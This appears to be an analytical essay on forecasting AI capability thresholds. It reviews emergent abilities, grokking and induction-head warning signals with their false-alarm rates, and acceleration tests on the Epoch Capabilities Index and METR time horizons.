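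The adjustment is less convincing for GSM8K than for MMLU because the roughly 600,000 mathematics examples used as practice for GSM8K may teach mathematics as well as the format. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) adds that, for reasoning tasks, different practice sets can give the same model substantially different scores. The apparent threshold therefore depends partly on which set the researcher picks.

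A near-chance score on a test for a dangerous ability is weak evidence that a model lacks that ability. The model may only lack practice with the test's format, and a user could easily supply that practice. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) found that easier formats revealed abilities earlier in training.

### A forecast from smaller models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this effect of practice to try to predict when an ability would appear, using only models that still scored near chance.

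They started with versions of OpenLLaMA, an openly available model, saved at different points in the training of its 3-billion-parameter size. They fine-tuned each version, meaning that they trained it further, on different amounts of task data. More data made the ability appear in weaker models. They described the pretraining loss E at which performance leaves chance with the formula

E = k(log D)^α + C

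where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which a model should manage the task without fine-tuning. Finally, they compared the prediction with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

They counted a prediction as successful if it was within 0.1 nats, the unit of loss, of the true value. With all the 3-billion-parameter versions, it succeeded on all four tasks. To see how early it could work, they removed the most advanced versions and repeated the forecast:

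| Task | What it tests | How far ahead, in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Mathematics word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9 times |

A fourfold lead in computing power is useful but short. GPT-3's largest model took almost 14 times as much computing power as its second largest, so a forecast with this range could not have reached from one to the other. Snell and colleagues contrast their range with OpenAI's thousandfold range on tasks where small models already beat chance. Their forecasts were also not perfectly reliable, since one for GSM8K failed although an earlier one had succeeded.

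All four tasks were already known to jump, and the larger models already existed. Snell and colleagues kept those models out of the fitting, which is a safeguard, but they also compared different formulas and settings on the same four tasks. The method could in principle predict that a task will not jump, by placing the threshold at a loss no model will reach. Snell and colleagues did not test it on tasks that stayed flat, so the results give a detection rate but no false-alarm rate.

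The researchers did make one forecast without knowing the answer. All three sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2, up to 70 billion parameters, scored near zero on APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The method predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The researchers had no larger model to check this against. A fair check would need one trained on the same data, so later successes by other models can't show whether the forecast was right.

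This forecast also shows how loose the success criterion can be. On LLaMA 2's curve, going from 70 to 325 billion parameters lowers the loss by only about 0.15 nats, so an error of 0.1 nats would correspond to a nearly threefold error in model size.

### Tasks that follow no simple curve

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study without selecting those where performance had jumped. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it jumped, got worse, rose and fell, varied noisily or showed no trend.

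Results on the same task could also differ between experiments. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one set of models but improved smoothly in another. The two experiments differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Performance on BoolQ showed no trend in the second set, but only because those models covered too narrow a range of loss. Whether a jump appears therefore depends partly on the experiment.

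Later papers have not solved the problem. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to replace fixed formulas with a more flexible forecasting method, but still describes reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that better scoring reduces the irregularities without removing them. The most encouraging finding it cites, from Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), is that pretraining loss tracked ability even across different model designs as long as the training data stayed the same, which is rarely the case for successive commercial models.

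The studies differ in what they could reveal about a warning:

| Study | Tasks without a jump | Forecast before the result | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Yes, in BIG-Bench | No | 3 to 13 sizes in each main family |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Only in the BIG-Bench survey | Only of what rescoring would do | 4 sizes of GPT-3 |
| Zhao and colleagues | No | No | 2 sizes of Qwen2.5, plus many small models |
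| Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues | Not in the two main tests | No | 56 models |
| Snell and colleagues, four tasks | No | No, but larger models held out | 1 size to fit, 2 to check |
| Snell and colleagues, APPS | Outcome unknown | Yes, unchecked | 3 sizes |
| Lourie and colleagues | Yes | No | 5 sizes in one of two datasets |

None of these studies combined all the parts of a proper test. Before training a larger model, a developer could record a forecast for every task on which its current models perform at chance, then publish the misses and false alarms together. BIG-Bench had enough tasks for this when PaLM came out. With 45 tasks on which performance stayed flat, a false-alarm rate of 10% would have had a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, or somewhat more because the same models were tested on every task.

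## Experiments on training runs with negative cases

Researchers can train hundreds of copies of a small network from different random seeds and measure each one every few steps, because a copy may finish training within minutes on one graphics card. By contrast, nobody can rerun the climate, and few developers can afford to train a large language model twice. Researchers can also change the small network's data or design so that a particular skill can never appear. These runs are negative cases chosen in advance, like the water fleas kept in constant conditions.

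The threshold in these experiments is the point in a single training run at which a skill abruptly appears.

### Grokking and induction heads

Most of the experiments use one of two abrupt changes. The first is a late jump in accuracy on unseen examples, which *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described in networks trained on small tables of calculations. A typical task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 97. The network trains on some of the pairs, and the researchers test it on the rest. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), one network memorised its training pairs within 300 steps but took about 7,000 steps to get the unseen pairs right. For much of the time in between, training accuracy was near perfect and test accuracy stayed low, so neither showed whether a jump was coming.

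The second change is the formation of induction heads. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and the word "Ada" comes up again, an induction head makes "Lovelace" a more likely continuation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains that this takes two attention heads, which are components that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. A previous-token head in an early layer marks each token with the one before it. The induction head, in a later layer, finds the place marked "Ada" and copies the token there. A one-layer model can't do this, because the second head needs the output of the first. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly, early in training, in models with more than one layer.

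Developers can even predict roughly when this will happen before training begins. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted this formula:

steps until induction heads form ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Here B is the number of text sequences the model sees per step and C is their length in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps. When Aoyama and colleagues converted steps into tokens, the predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986. They also found settings in which induction heads never formed, such as sequences of 16 tokens or fewer. But the formula gives the same answer for runs that differ only in their random seed.

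Negative cases are harder to define for grokking, because a network that has not grokked after 10,000 steps might still do so after 100,000. Notsawo and colleagues estimated how long grokking takes for each amount of training data, and stopped a run if the network had not grokked within 1,000 steps after that. If researchers stop a run too soon, a correct alarm may look false. Blocked induction runs avoid this problem, because more training would not change their outcome.

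### Long leads that prove little

Several proposed signals come well before grokking, but few studies measure how often the same signals appear when no grokking follows. Notsawo and colleagues noticed that the training loss oscillates early in networks that later grok. They measured the oscillations over the first 400 steps for many combinations of settings, and found a pattern across settings similar to that of test accuracy after 10,000 steps. The main text shows the match in two heat maps, without a cut-off, a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. In 2026 Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer proposed spectral indicators for four kinds of abrupt change. These indicators track how variation inside a network is spread across different directions. According to *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), their study gives no false-alarm rate or lead time.

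*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) reports some of the longest lead times. Its signal measures how much the order of training examples matters. The method trains a model for one step on batch A and then one on batch B, repeats this in the opposite order from the same starting point, and compares the resulting weights. It raises an alarm when the difference, adjusted for the size of the steps, exceeds both ten times its early level and a fixed minimum. On the task of translating short commands into sequences of actions, the alarm came before 11 of 12 cases of grokking. In the slowest run, the alarm came at step 3,000 and grokking at step 115,000.

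The long lead is less impressive than it looks, because it occurred mainly when grokking was late. The alarm always came between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came anywhere from step 1,700 to step 115,000. Xu reports that the lead grows as the 1.18th power of the grokking time, and suggests that such growth is a universal property of grokking. But an alarm fixed at step 1,000 of every run would give a power of 1.21 on the same 11 runs, with almost as good a fit.

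The signal may still reflect something real, because grokking came later or not at all when Xu suppressed the related part of the weight updates. But in arithmetic runs that never grokked, the measured curvature grew 30- to 50-fold, well past the alarm rule's tenfold threshold. Only the rule's fixed minimum could have prevented an alarm in those runs.

In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) withdraws the claim, made in the paper's first version, that synchronisation causes and predicts grokking. Synchronisation occurs when many of a network's units settle on the same mathematical pattern. In new experiments, memorisation came before grokking in all 179 runs that grokked, and by a wider margin on average than synchronisation did. An alarm raised whenever a network finished memorising would therefore have caught every case of grokking in these runs,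 with a long lead. Synchronisation also predicted timing poorly. Its rank correlation with grokking time was only 0.18, where 1 would mean that the runs grokked in the same order as they synchronised.

A signal can also come before every case of grokking and still appear without it. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) tracked a measure that is high when a network's internal activity varies in many directions and low when it varies in only a few. It fell before grokking in all ten runs, to an average of about 0.61 when they grokked. In a simpler network without attention heads, it fell much further, from 0.76 to 0.15, but the network had not grokked after 80,000 steps.

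Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, did count false alarms. Their detector repeatedly fits a simple model to recent changes in a network's confidence in the right answers, and raises an alarm when the fit becomes poor. They tested it on 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not:

| Alarm rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that were right |
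|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 100% | 92% | 31% |
| Chosen in advance | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Strict | 40% | 25% | 40% |

An alarm that sounded in every run would have been right 29% of the time, so even the better rules added little. The detector looks much better by the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve, about 0.93, but that score comes from ranking whole runs. Joining the results of the three alarm rules with straight lines gives an area of only about 0.66. On another set of seeds, the chosen rule caught no cases of grokking.

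### Forecasting when a model learns to copy

Howe wanted to forecast when induction heads would form in each run, with a stated margin of error and a measured false-alarm rate. The main experiment used 45 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, trained on an artificial language in which the current token determined the probabilities for the next one. Stretches of text also recurred at varying distances, so a model that could copy from earlier in the text made better predictions.

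Thirty of the runs trained two-layer models with identical settings apart from the random seed. Ten more used the same design but trained on text without repeats, which gave the models nothing to copy. The last five trained models with only one layer, so they could not form induction heads.

Howe counted the skill as present when a model's copying advantage on repeated random sequences reached 2 nats in two consecutive measurements. An advantage of 2 nats means the model gives the right token about seven times as much probability. The alarm was based on the previous-token head. It sounded when a score for how strongly a head attends to the preceding token reached 0.10. The alarm sounded before the skill appeared in all 30 ordinary runs and did not sound in any of the 15 blocked runs.

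For comparison, Howe also tried an alarm based on the training loss, choosing its cut-off in hindsight to give it the best possible chance:

| | Previous-token head | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the time the skill appeared | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Median lead | 975 steps | 50 steps |
| Shortest lead | 825 steps | −25 steps |

Howe preregistered rank correlation as the measure for comparing the two alarms, and on that measure the new alarm did not beat the loss-based one. But the loss-based alarm ranked the runs well because it detected a change that was already under way, and in at least one run it came 25 steps too late. A forecast therefore has to come early enough as well as rank the runs well.

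The 30 runs were also very similar, which made forecasting easier. The skill appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so someone who knew that range could guess step 6,525 every time and always be within 875 steps. Forecasts based on the previous-token head were much narrower. Howe used 15 of the runs to measure the usual error, then gave a range for each of the other 15. The ranges were typically 300 steps wide, and all 15 contained the step at which the skill appeared.

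In every ordinary run, an alarm fixed at step 5,500 would also have gone off before the skill appeared, but it would have gone off in every blocked run too.

This signal works because the previous-token head is part of the copying circuit, so its appearance shows that half of the mechanism is in place. The signal is unrelated to critical slowing down. An early, gradual improvement in copying did not predict timing (rank correlation −0.03).

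### Blind tests in new settings

Howe then finalized the whole rule, recorded it publicly and applied it once to new runs. The rule predicted that the skill would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The first blind test used a wider model and less repetition in the text, and the second used a new language of the same kind. For the third, Howe changed the learning rate and replaced the fixed delay with a proportional one.

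| Blind test | Correct forecasts | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New learning rate, proportional rule | 5 of 5 | 0 of 2 |

The proportional rule was necessary because the fixed delay had succeeded partly by luck, as neither of the first two tests had changed the overall speed of learning much. When Howe halved the learning rate, the delay became 2.27 times as long. A typical delay of 975 steps would have grown to about 2,200, far outside the predicted range. Halving the batch size had a similar effect.

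Across 80 runs, the alarm had come at a median of 84% of the time it took the skill to appear. Howe therefore predicted that the skill would appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm. This rule adapts to slower or faster training but is much less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, the predicted range runs from step 6,105 to step 7,480, which makes it 1,375 steps wide instead of 300. Five successes out of five are also weak evidence of reliability, because the rule's true success rate could be as low as 55% at the 95% confidence level.

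### A language built to trap the alarm

The first blocked runs were an easy test. In that language, the next token depended only on the current one unless the text repeated, so removing the repeats also removed any reason to look at the previous token. In the ten runs without repeats, the score for the previous-token head never exceeded 0.061. Howe had expected the head to form anyway and cause false alarms.

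Howe then designed a language in which the next token also depended on the token before the current one. This made a previous-token head useful even to a model that had nothing to copy. The alarm went off in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. Changing the language had raised the false-alarm rate from 0% to 100% with the same cut-off.

Howe had predicted this failure and specified a second rule before running the test. This combined rule raises an alarm only if the previous-token score and an early improvement in copying both pass their cut-offs at the same measurement. Neither signal is reliable alone, since the copying signal also gave brief false alarms in two runs. The combined rule gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs or in the ten runs without repeats from the first language. In ten runs of the trap language that did learn to copy, its alarm came a median of 1,900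 steps early and ranked the runs perfectly.

The combined rule has been tested on only this one kind of negative case. Howe had abandoned two earlier designs, one because the models could not learn the language and the other because it gave them so much else to learn that induction heads did not form in time. A dangerous skill in a large model may share components with many harmless skills, and any of those harmless skills could cause the same kind of false alarm.

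### Few false alarms or robustness to change

Howe also looked for warnings of grokking in 466 runs on arithmetic and handwritten digits. In some runs, Howe altered the training recipe, for example by holding the weight norm (the overall size of the network's weights) constant. Such changes shifted the time of grokking by a factor of up to about 100.

In digit runs with the ordinary recipe, the monitor that best controlled false alarms combined several measurements, including the weight norm, which helped rule out false alarms. It gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay before grokking. Howe then tested it on runs with an altered recipe, in which the norm stayed at a level where ordinary runs never grokked. These networks still grokked, but the monitor's warning time collapsed. The weight norm alone did no better, with a median lead of zero.

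A simpler monitor, which measured only what the network had learned about the task, still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning under the altered recipes, but it was prone to false alarms when blocked runs resembled real ones. There is a trade-off because any method of dismissing false alarms relies on assumptions about how training normally goes. AI developers change their recipes between models, so a monitor tuned to avoid false alarms on the last model may miss the threshold in the new one.

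Howe partly solved this problem by combining the simple monitor with a permitted range for the weight norm, taken from earlier work on how grokking happens rather than fitted to the runs. This combination gave a median lead of 12,400 steps under the altered recipes, with no missed cases. It requires understanding the mechanism well enough to set the range in advance. Cut-offs fitted to either arithmetic or digits did not work on the other.

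In one set of arithmetic runs, no monitor could keep its false-alarm rate to 5%, because some blocked networks showed more apparent progress than networks that were about to grok. These blocked networks had built the complete internal structure for the task but still could not generalise.

The longest lead in the study came from a spectral probe that did not need the correct answers. It seemed to warn of grokking 34,200 steps ahead, more than three times as early as the best monitor for ordinary runs. The probe passed a first round of validation, but it raised false alarms on new blocked runs in a confirmation test that Howe had preregistered. It had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training recipe, which happened to correlate with grokking in the earlier data.

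### Zero false alarms in 33 runs

Across all the experiments on copying, the combined rule raised no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. Its true false-alarm rate could still be well above zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of 33 silent runs in a row is (1 − f)³³. Setting this to 5% gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/33) ≈ 0.087

None of the 33 runs produced a false alarm, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 9% at the 95% confidence level. Only 10 of the runs used the trap language, which was the harder test, and for those 10 alone the upper limit is 26%.

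The difference matters a great deal when thresholds are rare. The last column assumes that thresholds are near in 5% of cases and that the alarm catches all of them:

| Blocked runs, all silent | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is right at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 17% |
| 33 | 9% | 38% |
| 59 | 5% | 52% |
| 299 | 1% | 84% |

Small models make even the last row affordable, since Howe trained all of these networks on a single consumer graphics card.

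But more blocked runs help only if they resemble the cases the alarm will be used on. The simpler alarm, based on the previous-token head alone, also gave no false alarms in its first 15 blocked runs. The same calculation would have put its false-alarm rate below 18%, yet it gave a false alarm in all ten runs on the trap language.

### From small models to large ones

Howe's forecasts covered only one skill, in two-layer models trained on artificial languages. Howe also worked alone and registered the forecasts in a personal public repository, not with a third party.

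There is some evidence that larger models learn to copy in the same order. Howe examined saved versions of three families of public language models: Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2. In all three, the previous-token head appeared before the ability to copy. After 1 billion tokens of training, for example, OLMo-2 had the head but could not yet copy. It could copy by 21 billion tokens, but the measurements are too far apart to tell how much earlier the head appeared.

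Howe argues that public models can't be used to test forecasts for individual runs, because each configuration has only one run. That is no longer true of Pythia, because *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five model sizes, making 50 in total. One remaining obstacle is the gap between saved versions. In the Pythia models that Howe examined, copying appeared between steps 512 and 1,000, with no versions saved in between. If the warning's lead is about 16% of the time to the change, as in Howe's own runs, it would be only 80 to 160 steps. The 50 runs also include none in which the researchers deliberately blocked the change.

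A developer of the largest models typically has one run and no blocked version to compare it with. Howe suggests that developers create blocked versions by removing the training data a skill depends on or by changing the design. This was easy with an artificial language, where Howe could leave out the repeats. Finding every text that might help a model learn to write malicious software would be much harder, and training a second large model without those texts would be very expensive. A developer could block smaller models instead, but would have to show that an alarm tested on them still works on the large one.

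Knowing what to measure is an even bigger difficulty. Four years before Howe's study, Olsson and colleagues had described induction heads and the previous-token heads they depend on. Howe could therefore choose a skill certain to appear in ordinary runs and track a component already known to form before it. The blind tests showed that researchers can use this knowledge to predict when a familiar skill will appear in a new run. To predict a skill that no model has yet shown, they would have to identify its precursor without any examples to learn from.

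## Trends across released models

The threshold in this section is a rate of progress, usually twice the earlier rate. Anyone testing whether progress is speeding up has only one record to study, because nobody can rerun the history of commercial AI with progress held steady for comparison. Rival companies built the models in that record in different ways and tested them on different benchmarks.

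### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of this record. Early language models score near zero on hard mathematics, and recent ones score near 100% on easy tests, so neither kind of test can show how far apart an early and a recent model are. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the approach behind it, which uses one formula for every model and benchmark:

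score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4:

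| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

If a model has been tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, its two scores show how much harder the second is. A weak model tested only on the easy benchmark can then be compared with a strong model tested only on the hard one. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They fitted every C, D and α together so that the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones.

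The formula doesn't fix the zero point or the size of a unit. For example, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

The formula doesn't use release dates, yet the best models' scores rose almost linearly over time, by about 0.55 of the paper's units a year, or 13 ECI points. That makes it natural to look for a change in the rate.

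### An alarm for faster progress

Ho and colleagues built a simple alarm. A program fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, mainly to the models that led the field when they came out. It chooses the breakpoint itself, then calculates the slope ratio, the later rate divided by the earlier one. If the ratio exceeds a limit, such as 2, the alarm goes off. (Anthropic calculates a slope ratio of its own.)

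The alarm was tested on simulated histories. In a typical one, 600 models appeared at random times between 2020 and 2030. Capability rose steadily until 2027, then rose faster, while the difficulty of 30 benchmarks kept rising at the original rate. Each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks. The program received only the scores, excluding those near 0% or 100%, so it had to reconstruct capability from them before it could look for an acceleration.

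With moderate noise, the alarm detected a doubling of speed within two to three months if every model sped up. Raising the noise from half its normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection also took longer if only a quarter of the models sped up.

On simulated histories with no speed-up, however, the alarm went off 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging cases to investigate further.

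The false-alarm rate is high, so some of the quick detections of real speed-ups must have been luck. This might explain why the alarm caught an eightfold speed-up no faster than a fourfold one, which surprised Ho and colleagues. A good detector should react sooner to a larger change, as Page's running total does.

The paper does not fully describe its simulations. It refers readers to an appendix for a detailed analysis of false alarms, but the appendix lists only the settings that were varied, and these differ from the ones in the main text. The printed formula for simulated capability adds noise before the speed-up but not after it. That may be a misprint, but if the simulations also left out the later noise, the speed-up was easier to detect than a real one would be.

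### Choosing the breakpoint from the data

Much of the false-alarm problem probably comes from letting the program choose the breakpoint. Even when the underlying trend is steady, some runs of results fall above or below it by chance, and a program that searches for the best-fitting breakpoint will tend to pick the place where this variation looks most like a change in trend.

Suppose progress is steady on average, but each new model improves on the last by either 1 or 3 points, with equal chances. Six improvements in a row can then happen in 64 equally likely ways. An analyst who decides in advance to compare the last three improvements with the first three will find that the average at least doubled in 4 of the 64, or 6%. An analyst who chooses after seeing the data whether to split the record after the second, third or fourth improvement can find such a doubling in 15 of the 64, or 23%.

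Ho and colleagues' program picks the breakpoint that fits best, not the one with the largest ratio, so the effect won't be exactly the same size. But the program chooses from many more dates.

Breakpoints near the end of the record cause the most trouble because they leave only a short stretch for estimating the new slope. If models arrive at a constant rate, cutting a stretch to a quarter of its length makes its slope eight times as uncertain. One unusually good model at the end of a short stretch can produce a steep line. A fixed limit on the ratio doesn't adjust for this, so a doubling measured over three months counts the same as one measured over two years.

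Analysts can reduce the problem by naming a date, such as the release of a new kind of model, before they see the later scores. They can also run the whole search on thousands of simulated steady records and set the limit so that only 5% of those records exceed it, though this slows detection.

### What the alarm would be worth

Suppose someone runs this alarm today and it goes off. The base-rate formula needs a detection rate, d, which Ho and colleagues do not report, since they measured how long detection took. A generous assumption is 90%. If the person thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of a doubling in speed, the chance after the alarm is

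0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.38 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.432 ≈ 21%

The same calculation for other starting points and for the best and worst false-alarm rates gives:

| False-alarm rate | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 42% | 87% |
| 38% | 21% | 70% |
| 54% | 16% | 63% |

Someone who gives a speed-up a 10% chance before the alarm should still think it unlikely afterward, even in the best case. With that starting estimate, the alarm would be right more often than wrong only if its false-alarm rate were below 10%. Someone who already had good reason to expect a speed-up, perhaps because companies had just found a new way to train models, could learn more from the alarm.

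### The speed-up of 2024

Ho and colleagues also ran the test on real models, using data up to 17 November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The estimated breakpoint was April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards, or roughly 8 and 16 ECI points. The ratio was 1.95, below the limit of 2, so the alarm did not go off. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7 and the breakpoint moved to mid-2024.

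A ratio of 1.95 is almost the same evidence as 2.05, so it would be a mistake to lower a 50% belief in a speed-up to 14% just because the alarm stayed silent, as these error rates imply. A ratio of 2.05 would not have been strong evidence of a speed-up either. Simulated records with no speed-up exceeded 2 more than a third of the time, so ratios of 1.95 or higher must be at least that common among them.

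The case for a real speed-up rests mostly on other evidence. First, the faster pace has lasted. Epoch AI now estimates frontier progress at 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models of the older kind. Second, a different measure sped up in the same year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that models can complete, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that this length began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

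The acceleration also has a plausible cause. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first widely used reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Other companies soon followed. So a large and lasting change did show up in a sparse and messy record. If the rate doubles and stays there for two years, the later models end up far above the old trend line, which even crude methods can detect.

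An analyst in June 2024, two months after the supposed breakpoint, could not have known that the latest models would turn out to be the start of a faster trend. No reasoning model was on the market yet. Epoch's later table shows only three record-setting releases from April to June (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro). The published range for each score is at least 8 points wide, which is about a year of progress at the old rate.

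The April date may be an artifact of the method, which fits two trend lines that have to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper trend, the lines will meet before the jump. With slopes of 6 and 14 points a year, a jump of 3.3 points would move the meeting point five months earlier, from September to April. An analyst who looked for the cause in the spring of 2024 would then be looking too early.

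The earlier rate is also uncertain. In the same table, the original GPT-4 scores 125.8, with a range of 114.6 to 132.7. If its true score was 125.8, the climb to Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15 months later was only about 3 points a year. If it was 114.6, the climb was 12 points a year, not much slower than the pace since. Trend lines use many models, so they are steadier than this two-model comparison, but older models generally have wide ranges because they were tested on fewer of the benchmarks that connect them to recent ones.

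Ho and colleagues extended the trend line from September 2024, deliberately choosing the worst moment for a forecast, just as reasoning models arrived. That forecast also erred, but only slightly, underestimating the following year's results.

### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines the same question more carefully. It fits eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, METR's task lengths, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The curves include a straight line, a line with a bend, separate lines for reasoning models and others, an exponential, and a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a finite date.

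A flexible curve will always fit past data well, so Epoch judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It chose the six-month period in advance. It also ran the analysis with several ways of selecting models, partly because more frequent releases can be mistaken for faster progress.

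On three of the four measures, accelerating curves fit the data clearly better than a single straight line. The best fit was a pair of separate lines, with a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by progress two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, the WeirdML index, a single straight line fit best, although the index had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

Testing by prediction protects against chance bends much better than a slope ratio does, but it doesn't remove all hindsight. Each fit excluded later scores, but the people who chose the curves had already seen the whole record. Nobody would have proposed separate lines for reasoning models, for example, before such models existed.

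The three measures that agree also overlap, because they include many of the same models and the mathematics index uses benchmarks that also count towards the ECI. All three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

The comparison also could not show how progress would continue, because several of the accelerating curves predicted almost equally well but imply very different futures.

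### Whether the scale creates the bend

A bend in the trend is meaningful only if a one-point gain represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. A one-degree rise in Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but going from an IQ of 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 130 to 145. The ECI is like IQ in this way, because the size of its steps depends on modelling assumptions.

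Suppose the best models score 100, 110 and 120 in three successive years. On a scale that counts every point above 110 double, the scores would be 100, 110 and 130. The models would still rank in the same order, but progress would seem to have doubled in speed.

The ECI's steps are not completely arbitrary, because under its formula each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, e^α. For ARC-AGI, the odds rise by 23% per point, whether the model is weak or strong. But real benchmarks may not follow the formula. Ho and colleagues replaced its S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and the line predicted scores about equally well. The two scales therefore can't be distinguished using the data, and the paper does not report whether the 2024 bend is the same size on both.

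The trend in a single index can also change because the mix of skills behind it has changed. If companies concentrate on coding, and new benchmarks test mostly coding, the index may speed up while other skills improve at the old rate. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the scale into four, including scientific knowledge and the ability to act as an agent, and finds that how models compare with people varies widely across the four. However, its fit is also unstable, since four of its ten runs settled on a different solution, which moved some projected dates by months or even years.

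Ho and colleagues tested whether companies train for the benchmarks they advertise. They compared recent benchmarks on which leading companies had published scores with recent ones on which they had not. Models seemed 0.12 units better on the advertised benchmarks, equivalent to about 11 weeks of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large, so this one could be due to chance.

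I think the formula alone is unlikely to explain the speed-up, since METR's measure uses quite different units and also sped up in the same year. The choice of tasks is harder to rule out, and the WeirdML result is some reason to take it seriously.

### A changing yardstick

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the testers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then give the tasks to a model, fit a curve of its success rate against human time, and read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of human work, and the model usually takes much less time.

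METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, on which a constant doubling time makes a straight line. In January 2026 it replaced its set of tasks, removing 15, changing 53 and adding 73. It then tested 14 models again. METR lists the old and new horizons, including these:

| Model | Old horizon in minutes | New horizon in minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
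| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

On the new tasks, older models scored lower and newer ones higher, although the models themselves had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which makes the trend line 26% steeper. That increase is more than half the 40% speed-up that Epoch found in this kind of data. METR notes that most of the new values lie within the old margins of error, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

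Some people took the updated numbers as new information about AI. *METR time horizons now 10x year* called the faster estimate the most relevant part of the update and forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

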